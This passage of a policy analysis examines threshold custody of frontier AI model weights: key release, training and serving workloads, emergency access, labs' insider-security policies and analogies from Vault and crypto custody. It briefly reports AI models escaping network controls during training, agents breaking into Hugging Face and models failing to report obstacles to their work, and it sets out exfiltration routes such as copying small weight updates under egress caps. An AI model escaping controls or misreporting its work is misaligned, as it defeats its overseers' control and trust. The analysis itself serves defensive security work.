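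If 0.6% of the weights change in the trillion-parameter model from earlier examples, the update contains 6 billion new values. At four bytes for each position and two for each value, it takes 36 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the full model. Compression can reduce the update to about 19 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth of the full model's size.

Measurements support this arithmetic. Miahi and Belilovsky's system sent 108 megabytes per update instead of 14 gigabytes over the public internet. Hu and colleagues tested a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 accelerators, half for training and half for generation, with the fast network switched off. A full update took 45.6 seconds and a sparse one took 2.3 seconds. Their times for the 671-billion-parameter model are projections. Even inside one cluster, *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports about 12 seconds for a sparse update of a 30-billion-parameter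 model, and 83 to 89 seconds for one of the full-transfer systems it tested.

Sparse updates also make encryption practical. If an update is 50 times smaller, each host in the example above has to decrypt 5 gigabytes instead of 250, and its ordinary processors can do that in 2.5 seconds.

### Why a small update counts as a new model

Nobody can run a file with 1% of a model's weights alone, but anyone who has the previous version can write the new values into it and get the new model, bit-for-bit identical to the trainer's two-byte copy. The lab should therefore register the update and its base together as one complete new version, with the fingerprint of the rebuilt weights, and give the update the same protection as a full copy of the new model.

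If updates were unprotected, approval to read the base would extend to every later version. A researcher approved to study the 1 March version could collect the updates and reconstruct the 15 March version, which may be much more capable. Even if the researcher missed an update, later ones would still work, because they contain new values rather than differences. A few weights would be out of date, but the model would probably run almost as well.

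Small updates also weaken egress limits, because these caps on outgoing data rely on weights being large. Under a hypothetical cap of 100 gigabytes a day, copying a 2-terabyte model takes 20 days, but copying one compressed update takes less than five hours. A thief who already had the base model could get the result of a whole training run by copying only the weights that had changed by the end. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work that found changes in 5% to 30% of the parameters. Including one bit per parameter to mark which have changed, the thief would need to copy 0.2 to 0.7 terabytes, so a cap that works well for the base model may be too loose for later versions.

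Some labs already store such updates outside the training cluster. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, generated attempts for its Composer 2 model in the United States and Europe. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each cluster downloaded a chain of updates from ordinary cloud storage and rebuilt the weights without a direct connection to the trainer. Custody can work with this arrangement if the updates are encrypted and only approved clusters can get the keys. Without encryption, anyone with access to the storage account and one old copy of the model could rebuild each new version of the weights from anywhere.

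### Researchers who need to look inside

People also want to read checkpoints during training. Poolside automatically evaluates unfinished checkpoints from every training experiment. For each checkpoint to be tested, Cursor's system reserves machines, copies the weights to them across regions and runs the test with the same software that customers use. A lab that tests a 90-day run every 12 hours makes 180 reads, nearly all of them routine.

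Other reads are harder to predict. Poolside made the final base version of its smaller model by averaging the last ten checkpoints, so a single decision about the recipe required reading ten files. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes research as self-service, meaning that any researcher can trace an experiment's history and build a new experiment from it. Someone outside the core team ran the first stages of the smaller model's post-training. AI agents use the same system to design experiments, monitor runs and look for faults. A keyholder who gets a request from an agent can't learn much by checking who sent it.

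Custody requirements depend on whether someone using a checkpoint needs the file itself or only answers from the model. An evaluator usually needs only answers, so the lab can load the checkpoint on approved machines and let the evaluator send it questions without handing over the weights.

A good deal of debugging can also be done with fingerprints of the weights and training statistics, neither of which gives a thief the weights. Poolside regularly compares fingerprints of copies that should be identical. These checks caught several mistakes in its training software, including one in the program that saves checkpoints. In another case, engineers traced strange values in the training statistics to a single machine that was miscalculating.

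Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is more demanding. Researchers may want to read individual weights, record what happens in every layer or change part of the model to see what breaks. Their code changes constantly, which makes attested key release a poor fit. A lab could instead give them a closed research cluster where they can run any code but export only small results, such as charts and tables. This would annoy researchers who need to export a larger file, and a patient insider could still smuggle out weights in small pieces, but the keyholders would not have to judge each experiment.

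### Approving the run instead of its steps

The workable arrangement is for keyholders to authorize the whole run before it starts and afterwards approve only what leaves its boundary. The authorization would have to specify:

- the checkpoint from which the run starts
- the clusters it may use, including spare machines and those reserved for evaluation
- the programs that may handle decrypted weights
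- the storage where it may write encrypted checkpoints and updates
- the date on which the permission ends.

Inside this boundary, machines restart the job, send new weights and run the planned evaluations without human approval. The keyholders' servers release keys only to machines that match the authorization. People have to approve a transfer to another cluster, a copy for an outside evaluator or the release of a finished model. In the 14-day example, there might be eight approvals: one authorization, five transfers and two unexpected requests. These would take each keyholder 16 minutes instead of 134 hours, not including the time reviewers spend on the software.

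The programs may change during the run. Poolside had to adjust its method several times while training its larger model, for instance by making one calculation more precise to keep training stable. If every such change needs a new review, the cluster may sit idle waiting for reviewers instead of keyholders. The lab can reduce this problem by separating settings from code. Engineers could then change the learning rate or precision without another review, within limits the keyholders have approved, but they could not add a function that writes weights to a new place.

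The list of machines may also change. Xiao and colleagues mention one system that adds generating machines as the model's answers get longer, and another that borrows machines normally used to serve customers. The authorization therefore has to cover machines that may join later. A borrowed machine holds a copy of the weights in memory, so the software has to erase that copy before the machine goes back.

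This leaves a lot of power with the people who run the cluster, who can decide what the model practices and which behavior earns a high score. A run the keyholders approved as training for a coding assistant could also produce a model that is good at breaking into computers or loyal to one executive. The keyholders would find out only if they insisted on seeing evaluations before the model left the boundary. Before the model left, that executive could also use the unfinished version inside the cluster without copying anything.

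Administrators could also try to get weights out through a debugging tool, a faulty machine sent away for repair or a storage system that somebody connected by mistake. Two-party authorization, attestation, egress limits and guards who don't report to the administrators all make this harder. But a lab would need these controls even without a split key, and a split key doesn't make up for weak controls inside the boundary.

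Keyholders can keep some influence over a training run by approving it one week at a time. A 90-day run would need 12 renewals after the first week, which is little work. But a missed renewal could idle 16,000 accelerators, at a cost of $32,000 an hour in the earlier example, so the lab would want each renewal several days before the previous approval expires. The lab would also have reason to fear that a keyholder might use the deadline to bargain.

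The boundary is easiest to enforce if training has its own machines and software. Poolside uses the same software to generate attempts, run evaluations and serve customers, and can start serving another model within seconds. Sharing software saves work, but if these uses also share machines and permissions, a new model can reach customers without crossing a boundary that the keyholders control.

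## Can custody keep pace with serving and new releases?

Custody can keep pace with serving if machines deliver the keys automatically, because a large service restarts copies of its models hundreds of times a day. New releases are easier, since labs already wait days or weeks before a major launch and people can approve the release in that time. Emergencies are harder, because a lab that has to go back to last week's model at night can't wait for people to meet and approve the change.

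### How weights reach the machines

Once a lab chooses a version to release, it has to copy the weights file to every data center that will serve it. Under custody, the lab would encrypt the file first. Copying 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit line takes about 27 minutes. The keyholders don't need to be involved, because the copy is unreadable without the key. When a replica starts, its machines read the file from nearby storage, obtain the key and decrypt the weights into accelerator memory.

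The replica has to repeat this whenever that memory is cleared. A broken accelerator or a power cut clears it without warning. Updates to the serving software usually require a restart, and a new version of the model means loading a different file. Demand also varies over the day, so a lab may shut replicas down at night, use the accelerators for research and restart the replicas in the morning.

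Anthropic has a strong reason to move machines around like this. In its IPO filing, the company describes its computing capacity as one resource shared by all workloads and says that customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. The company doesn't disclose how it divides capacity among training, research and serving.

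### Other companies' buildings

Much of this hardware belongs to other companies. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that customers can use Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top general model, through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The accelerators are Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD.

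Anthropic also rents whole sites. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's compilation of public records, describes exclusive access to Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which supplies Nvidia capacity, over terms that run into 2029. Forkast reports a six-year deal for a site in Norway. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to have its own data centers. Fewer outsiders would then have access to the machines, but more of the buildings would be under the control of the executives whom custody is supposed to restrain.

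OpenAI is adding hardware of its own design. In August 2026 it published *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, about a chip built for running models. Google designs the TPUs that it rents to Anthropic.

It isn't always obvious which company operates a model. Goel lists two versions of Anthropic's service on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Anthropic hosts the version offered on Microsoft's platform. If Google's engineers run the serving software, the keyholders have to approve Google's program as well as Anthropic's, and reviewers need to see Google's code.

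A cloud company could hold one of the shares because it doesn't answer to the lab's chief executive, but it would be a strange choice if it competes with the lab. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. Such a provider would already control the machines that hold the decrypted weights, and a share would also give it a say in when its competitor may start a model. In a three-of-five scheme, it couldn't block a release alone.

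### 890 keys a day

Suppose a lab serves one large model on 100,000 accelerators, fewer than half the number at Colossus 1. At 16 accelerators per replica, it runs 6,250 replicas. If each restarts once a week, the key system has to deliver keys about 890 times a day, or once every 97 seconds on average.

Hardware failures would cause only a small part of these restarts. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 100,000 accelerators would fail about 49 times a day. The other restarts would come from software updates, new versions and changes in demand. One restart a week may be too low an estimate. If the lab also turned a third of its replicas over to research every night, it would need another 2,080 keys each morning.

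At two minutes per approval, 890 requests would take each of three keyholders almost 30 hours a day.

Idle accelerators are less of a problem in serving than in training, because the other 6,249 replicas keep running while one waits for a key. If each replica waited ten minutes at its weekly restart, the fleet would lose 0.1% of its time, worth about $33,000 a week at the earlier price of $2 per accelerator-hour. Four-hour waits would waste 2.4%, or $800,000 a week. A rich company could afford even that, but keyholders would have to approve a restart every 97 seconds on average, and the company couldn't find people willing to do so.

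Many replicas can also restart at once. If a data center with 1,000 replicas loses power, all of them need keys when the power returns. The threshold system described earlier could handle 64 requests per second, so delivering those keys would take 16 seconds, and supplying the whole fleet would take 98 seconds. Attested key release can deliver the keys under a policy that the keyholders approved in advance.

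Decryption takes longer than delivering the key. With two hosts per replica, each has to decrypt 1 terabyte, which takes more than eight minutes at the 2 gigabytes per second assumed earlier. If the storage could supply 10 gigabytes per second to each host, an unencrypted start would take under two minutes. The difference hardly affects weekly restarts, but it matters when demand jumps and customers are waiting for new replicas. A lab would want faster decryption, perhaps on the accelerators, or a few spare replicas already running.

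### When the key system fails

If the key system fails, the running replicas keep serving requests because they already have the weights in memory. But a replica that restarts can't come back, so the service loses about 37 replicas an hour, or 14% in a day. If the lab postpones every planned restart, only hardware failures remain, and the loss falls to about 0.8% a day.

The lab can therefore survive a day without keys as long as nothing else goes wrong. During that day it can't add capacity or install a security fix that requires a restart, and if a data center loses power, its replicas stay down.

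A threshold helps here because the system can lose some of its servers and keep working. Suppose each keyholder's server is available 99% of the time and they fail independently:

| Arrangement | Expected time without keys per year |
|---|---|
| One server | 3.7 days |
| Three of five | 5 minutes |
| Five of five | 18 days |

Five minutes is optimistic because failures are often connected. If all five servers run the same software, one faulty update can stop them all, and an outage at a cloud company that hosts three of them can stop those three at once. Keeping the servers independent therefore matters for availability as well as security. The lab should never update all five on the same day.

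Under the renewable authorization described earlier, a failure in the key system would interrupt serving if permissions expired every hour. The lab could instead let each permission last 24 hours and have replicas renew it after 12. Replicas already running would then keep running through any outage shorter than 12 hours. But keyholders who want to withdraw a model may have to wait up to a day for the last replica to stop, unless the lab has a separate stop command.

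### Four kinds of chip, one policy

Ideally, the keyholders would approve one sentence, such as "the reviewed serving program may open this model on protected machines until the end of March". With several kinds of hardware, the approval becomes a long list, because each chip family needs its own compiled program and drivers and so produces a different measurement. If Anthropic's four families each had two generations in service and two approved versions of the firmware, one release of the serving software would need 16 entries. During an update, the old release has to stay valid until the last machine has switched, so the list would grow to 32 entries.

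Software can maintain the list, but people still have to review the code behind it. The earlier example assumed that a lab changes 3,000 lines of serving software a week and that a review takes ten hours. If half of those lines are specific to one chip family, and each of the other three families has as many changed lines of its own, a week's review covers 7,500 lines and takes 25 hours.

OPAQUE reported trial runs of its custody tool on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but not on TPUs or Trainium. TPUs in a Google data center raise a further problem, because Google makes the chip, owns the building and competes with the lab. Keyholders who rely on Google's signature are trusting it to report on itself. With an Nvidia processor in a Microsoft data center, at least two companies would have to cooperate to deceive the keyholders, or one would have to break the other's protection.

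A common policy can set a minimum that every platform must meet and leave the technical details to a separate checker for each chip. This keeps the keyholders' decision readable, but if the minimum is low enough for every platform to meet, a thief will target the weakest platform.

The lab could keep its most capable models off platforms that fall short. This would be expensive for a company that already has more demand than computing power. If the excluded platform has 20% of the capacity, the lab loses up to 20% of its service for those models, much more than it is likely to lose from the slowdown of confidential computing on the other platforms. A lab would probably ask for an exception until the hardware improves, and the keyholders should at least put an end date on it.

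People can easily approve a new site. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the keyholders would have months to inspect a new data center before it needs its first key.

### How often labs release models

Labs now release new models every few weeks. Between 9 June and 28 September 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5, Sonnet 5 (released 30 June; *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Its *Announcements* page also lists Fable 5.2 on 9 November, for a total of at least seven releases in 153 days, or about one every 25 days.

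OpenAI was faster, releasing seven models on five dates in eight weeks. Its *Release* page lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Its *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November.

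The most important releases are less frequent. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker's median of 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

If keyholders met for four hours before every release, the time IANA sets aside for a DNS key ceremony, each would spend about 57 hours a year at Anthropic's release pace and about 130 at OpenAI's recent pace. Some outside experts would accept that as a part-time job, but most would probably want to approve the smaller releases remotely.

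Old models add to the work because they stay in service. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI usually gives developers six months' notice before ending their access to a generally available model. After the December shutdown, OpenAI will still offer developers at least ten models. Customers' fine-tunes stop working on the same day as their base model, which makes custody easier because one end date in the key policy can end access to the base and everything built on it.

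### A new name doesn't always mean new weights

The keyholders need a better way to sort releases than by name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) states that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. If those safeguards are separate programs around the model, both products could use one weight file, which the keyholders would approve once. The difference in safeguards would still matter to them, because someone who can switch a running replica from Fable's safeguards to Mythos's gets a more dangerous product without needing a key.

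Models can also change a lot between minor versions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model that OpenAI rates High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI also rates it Critical for cybersecurity.

Measured capability is a better guide. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to update its framework if a model's capabilities change materially. OpenAI has also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A custody rule could use the same thresholds, requiring a full review when a model crosses one and a quick approval otherwise.

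### How long each kind of change can wait

The waits in this table are judgments about what a lab could tolerate, not measured limits.

| Change | Tolerable wait for keyholders | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Days, or weeks if testing takes that long anyway | The lab plans the launch months ahead |
| Minor update | About a day | The date can move, but updates are frequent |
| Safety patch | An hour or two | Users or outsiders are at risk until it is installed |
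| Emergency rollback | None beyond loading time | The current version is failing or doing harm |

Human approval is best suited to the release of a new model, because theft could do the most damage then and many people are already checking the model. The keyholders can do most of their work during those checks. But the lab may not choose the final checkpoint until a day before launch, so the keyholders should settle the conditions for approval earlier and leave only the fingerprint of the chosen file to approve at the end.

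A minor update can usually wait a day because the previous version still works. A lab may be less willing to wait when its competitors are releasing models. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days, and in such a month a marketing department would oppose even a one-day delay. The delay has a commercial cost, though probably a small one for a product that customers use for months.

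Safety patches often don't change the weights. According to Infobae, for example, the GPT-6.2 models too often failed to report obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, and OpenAI reduced the problem by adding instructions to its coding tool. A lab can also adjust a filter or block an account without a new key, as long as the keyholders' policy separates settings from code, as it should for training runs.

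A patch that retrains the model produces new weights. Training and testing them takes hours or longer, so the keyholders can prepare meanwhile. An hour or two for final approval is then tolerable, but a day would leave a model with a known weakness in service for too long.

### Compared with the gates labs already accept

OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and from internal to external deployment, under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Keyholders could read the same documents and decide at the same points, so custody would add a signature to a review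 that takes place anyway.

The US government asks for much more time. Under an order of 2 June 2026, it invites developers to give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World. Participation is voluntary, and a classified test of cyber capability determines which models are covered. Semafor cites a Politico report that the arrangement would apply only to top-tier products from US developers. A one-day approval after a 30-day review would lengthen the wait by about 3%, and an approval given during the review wouldn't lengthen it at all.

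However, the 30 days are an upper limit, and the government doesn't plan to publish the framework's details. OpenAI's releases also suggest that not every model has a separate wait. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, so 30-day reviews of both would have overlapped. The comparison is therefore fair for major releases but weak for minor ones.

Labs have also accepted long interruptions in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports a later 11-day halt, after a model in training got through a gap in network controls on 20 September. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

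These pauses show that a lab can survive a delay much longer than a custody approval, but not that it would accept delays every few weeks from people it can't overrule. Each company chose its own pause and could end it, whereas three keyholders who refuse to sign can hold up a launch indefinitely. A lab deciding whether to accept custody may worry more about that power than about the day each approval takes.

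### Rollbacks approved in advance

Stopping a model is easier than replacing it, because shutting down a replica doesn't require a key. According to IT之家, OpenAI's Control Room can cut off the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research jobs don't each need their own shutdown mechanism. Customer-facing services need a similar system, and nobody should need a keyholder's approval to use it.

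Going back to an older version requires a key if its replicas are no longer running. To avoid a delay, the keyholders can keep the previous version's permission valid for, say, 30 days after they approve a new one. The same program on the same machines may then open either version's file, and an engineer can start the rollback without calling anyone. The keyholders lose little, because they have already approved the older version, which is usually the less capable of the two.

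The example fleet would need 98 seconds to get the keys for a full rollback, but loading the weights would take longer. If the lab restarts a tenth of its replicas at a time and each group takes ten minutes, the rollback lasts 100 minutes. A lab can shorten rollbacks by trying a new version on a small part of the fleet first. If a fault shows up while only 5% of the replicas run the new version, the lab can move those 312 replicas back in about ten minutes.

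Sometimes the older version is already running. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it generally retires ChatGPT models that are two generations back to free computing power, so the generation just before the newest stays in service for a while. If the newest model fails, OpenAI could send requests to its predecessor without new keys, as far as capacity allows.

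Permission to roll back to an older version is dangerous if that version has a serious flaw. Suppose a lab discovers on Thursday that Tuesday's model can be tricked into giving weapons instructions, and installs a patched model. If Tuesday's version stays on the rollback list, an attacker inside the company can restore the flaw through an approved procedure. The lab should remove the flawed version from the list as soon as the patch works and name an earlier, safe version as the new fallback. Any single keyholder could be allowed to remove a version, since removal unlocks nothing, but adding one should require three keyholders.

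### Emergency access

Some emergencies won't be on any list. Three key servers may fail at once, or a patch may need new weights on a public holiday. There can be little time to respond. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If fixing such a problem requires a key, a four-hour wait would be about 13 times as long as those two steps combined.

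Many organizations handle urgent cases with emergency access, which lets staff act first and answer for it afterwards. For model weights, a workable version might let two people on duty, one of them from outside the lab, approve a new file for 12 hours. All keyholders would get an immediate alert and review the case within three days. Unless they confirmed the approval, it would expire and the machines would have to erase the weights.

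An emergency override that lets two people unlock the model has a serious flaw if those two can also decide what counts as an emergency. A scheme that normally needs three of five keyholders then has a threshold of two. The lab may be able to punish a thief after a later review, but it can't undo the theft of the weights.

The lab can reduce the danger by limiting what the emergency procedure can do. The procedure could allow only attested machines on the existing list to open the model, so the weights never go to a person or a new site. Export, new data centers and variants without safeguards would always need the full threshold, because hardly any emergency requires them. The lab could also keep the threshold at three and pay the keyholders' organizations to have someone on duty. Keeping three people ready to answer within 15 minutes is expensive, but their salaries are a small expense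 for a company that spends billions on renting computing.

Emergency access could also become routine. If 1% of the 890 daily key deliveries failed and staff used the emergency procedure for each, they would use it about nine times a day. People would soon stop investigating that many alarms, and a theft could go unnoticed among them. Failed restarts therefore need a separate automatic remedy, such as moving the replica to another approved machine.

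Deadlines create the same pressure. If normal approval takes a day and emergency approval takes ten minutes, a team that is late for a launch will be tempted to call its problem urgent. A fast normal procedure for minor updates removes much of that temptation. The keyholders should also receive a count of emergency uses with the reason for each, and a missed launch date should never count as one. If the same technical fault appears three times in a quarter, the keyholders can write an ordinary rule for it, so that alarms become rare enough again for someone to look at them.

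## How much friction do organisations accept before they make exemptions?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a frontier lab's staff will wait for an approval before looking for a way around it. The nearest evidence, from labs that use two-party authorization and other industries that split keys, suggests that people tolerate an approval they rarely need and can get within minutes. If the approval holds up daily work, or wakes someone whenever a server restarts, organisations tend to automate it, narrow it or exempt people from it.

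### Asking a colleague at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, under the two-party authorization described earlier, an employee who requests access to model weights also has to log in with a physical security key, and the second person has to approve at the time of the request. This is one of more than 100 controls Anthropic introduced for ASL-3, its third tier of safeguards, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

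A lab can evidently require staff to get a colleague's approval and still release models every few weeks. This is weak evidence that threshold custody would work, because a colleague at the next desk can approve a request in a minute and three independent keyholders usually can't. Anthropic's report also omits how many requests staff make, how long they wait and how often a colleague refuses.

Anthropic has tried to keep the burden low. On the update page for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to end permanent high-level access to weights and to give researchers convenient tools that don't touch the weights directly. It also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and says its review rules don't significantly slow engineering.

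Even so, the controls had gaps from the start. The first item on Anthropic's list of further work is to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". The report does not give the number of exceptions or bypasses. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of the staff, close to the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that Anthropic had expected to need.

### Which insiders count

Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders it promised to stop under its ASL-3 security standard. Its safety policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, in what it calls a minor revision, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

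Anthropic's policy defines a basic insider as someone with no access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. Taken literally, this makes anyone entitled to use the two-party procedure a sophisticated insider. The procedure still makes theft harder for such people, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its defenses are sufficient against them. That matters a lot because they are the people threshold custody is meant to restrain.

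The change led to a public dispute about cloud companies. Anthropic still promised to stop corporate espionage teams, and its models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and that a competent team could then extract the weights. Anthropic would therefore probably be in breach of its own policy. The critic thought an attempt was unlikely but pointed out that the policy made no exception for unlikely thefts.

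A member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the ASL-3 protections cover all the company's deployments, including those in the cloud. A second employee said the May change had put this threat out of scope, but later gave a narrower reading in which sophisticated insiders are people with authorized access to the weights. Cloud workers who can touch the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights would then still be in scope, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to systems instead of access to weights.

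The critic had expected the exception to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. The second employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. Neither side published a count. The dispute shows how a company can exempt a large group by changing a footnote while leaving all its controls in place. It doesn't show that friction caused the change. The employee gave a different reason for the limited scope, saying that the main worry at this level of capability was individuals and small terrorist groups.

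Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic also recommends that labs restrict what insiders can do, "up to and including the company's CEO", which is much closer to the purpose of threshold custody. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

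Anthropic's plan for such models relies more on monitoring. The company wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of misconduct by people or models. Logging hardly delays anyone, so it is much easier to introduce than a veto, but it can only help catch a thief and can't recover stolen weights.

The policy also gives a reason why a lab might tolerate less delay than its managers would like. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace. It promises to delay its work as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. That promise doesn't apply when a competitor is a few weeks behind, and even a short wait for keyholders would then look like a significant loss of the lab's lead.

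### OpenAI and the price of speed

Employees at OpenAI warned their leaders about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. The account relies on five people familiar with the matter. Some of those who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

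Their complaints were mostly about openness inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access to it could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Staff often modified the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers test new models, and nobody consistently checked the modified versions for security problems. Staff can make changes like these to get their work done, and leave them in place, without a manager signing an exemption.

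Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is one former employee's opinion, but it fits the complaints.

OpenAI answered that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access rules, and doesn't store model weights in the shared repository. The last point limits what the complaints can show about custody, because a company that is careless with research notes may still protect its weights carefully. However, the same managers decide how much delay to accept for both.

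Organisations' tolerance for friction can change quickly after an incident. In August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to a Reuters source. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. After Reuters asked for comment on its findings, OpenAI announced it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

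A burst of work like this can build a key system, but threshold custody also needs people to keep answering requests and reading code years after the last incident. Anthropic warned in 2023 that it is tempting to neglect security when everything is going well.

### 262 controls in a year

RAND is more optimistic about what labs can do. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls cover theft by organized crime and insiders, and RAND designed them so that a lab could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months, or about five to ten a week.

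This is a judgment about feasibility and does not show that any lab has done it. RAND was similarly confident about its priority measures in 2024. A measure can be feasible to install and still annoy the people who have to use it. The total also does not show that RAND demands more than twice as much as Anthropic, because one organization may split into five controls what another counts as one.

The burden probably rises steeply above that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has a similar scale for protecting research ideas. Its two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The two highest could require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare. Threshold custody would be hard to place on this scale, because it is meant to guard against the most powerful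 insiders but could leave most employees' working day almost unchanged.

Other industries accept a lot of friction when someone outside the company insists on it. RAND has studied how security standards take hold in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to draw lessons for AI. A nuclear plant's manager can't drop a rule just because a competitor has, but a lab that adopts custody voluntarily can drop it for that reason unless a contract or law backs its keyholders.

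### Three people for every restart

HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and encryption keys, has Shamir's scheme built in. A Vault server starts "sealed", meaning it holds encrypted data but can't read it. By default, Vault splits the unsealing key into five shares, and three people have to enter theirs before the server can work.

This is tolerable for a server that restarts twice a year. But a company that ran five servers and restarted each one every week to install updates would need 15 entries a week, or 780 a year, and more whenever a machine failed at night.

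HashiCorp therefore offers automatic unsealing. The server sends its encrypted key to a cloud key service or a hardware security module, which decrypts it without involving a person. The organisation running the server still splits a recovery key among several people, but they need it only for rare administrative tasks. The recovery key can't unseal the server if the key service is unavailable.

With this feature, a server can start without waiting for keyholders, but the threshold no longer protects ordinary starts. An administrator who controls both the server and its access to the key service can unseal the server without anyone else. The feature's existence shows that the maker of a threshold system saw a need for a way around the keyholders, though not how many companies use it. A lab that needs 890 keys a day, as in the earlier serving example, would feel that need much sooner.

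Attested key release is also automatic, but with several independent brokers, no single administrator controls it.

### Offline reserves and working funds

Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers have a similar problem, because whoever controls the signing keys can move the money, and nobody can reverse the transfer. They usually keep most of the money in "cold" wallets, which keep their keys offline and often require several signers. They keep a smaller amount in online "hot" wallets, from which they can pay customers within minutes.

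Hot wallets are an exemption from custody, but regulators can limit it. Japan requires exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency offline and to back the rest with an equal amount of their own, so an exchange that wants a larger exemption has to put up more of its own assets. Hong Kong requires 98% offline.

The arrangement works because money can be divided. A thief who empties a hot wallet holding 5% of the funds gets only that 5%. A lab can't put 5% of a model into daily use, because each working copy contains all of the weights. If it keeps 95 copies locked up and leaves five readable, a thief needs only one of the five. The lab can still limit how many people and machines have access to working copies, but it can't limit a theft to a small fraction of the model.

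### Bybit's signers approved the wrong transaction

Requiring several signers doesn't help much if they can't see what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, then the largest known theft of its kind. The FBI blamed North Korea. The money was in a cold wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, and they approved this one without being able to see what it would do.

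Bybit's signers thought they were making a routine transfer to a working wallet. Attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the sending wallet's software, and changed the web page on which Bybit's staff prepared transactions. The page showed the expected transfer, but the instruction sent for signing replaced the program that controlled the sending wallet. This gave the attackers control of the wallet without their having to steal the signers' keys. The signers' hardware devices displayed technical data that was hard to check by eye.

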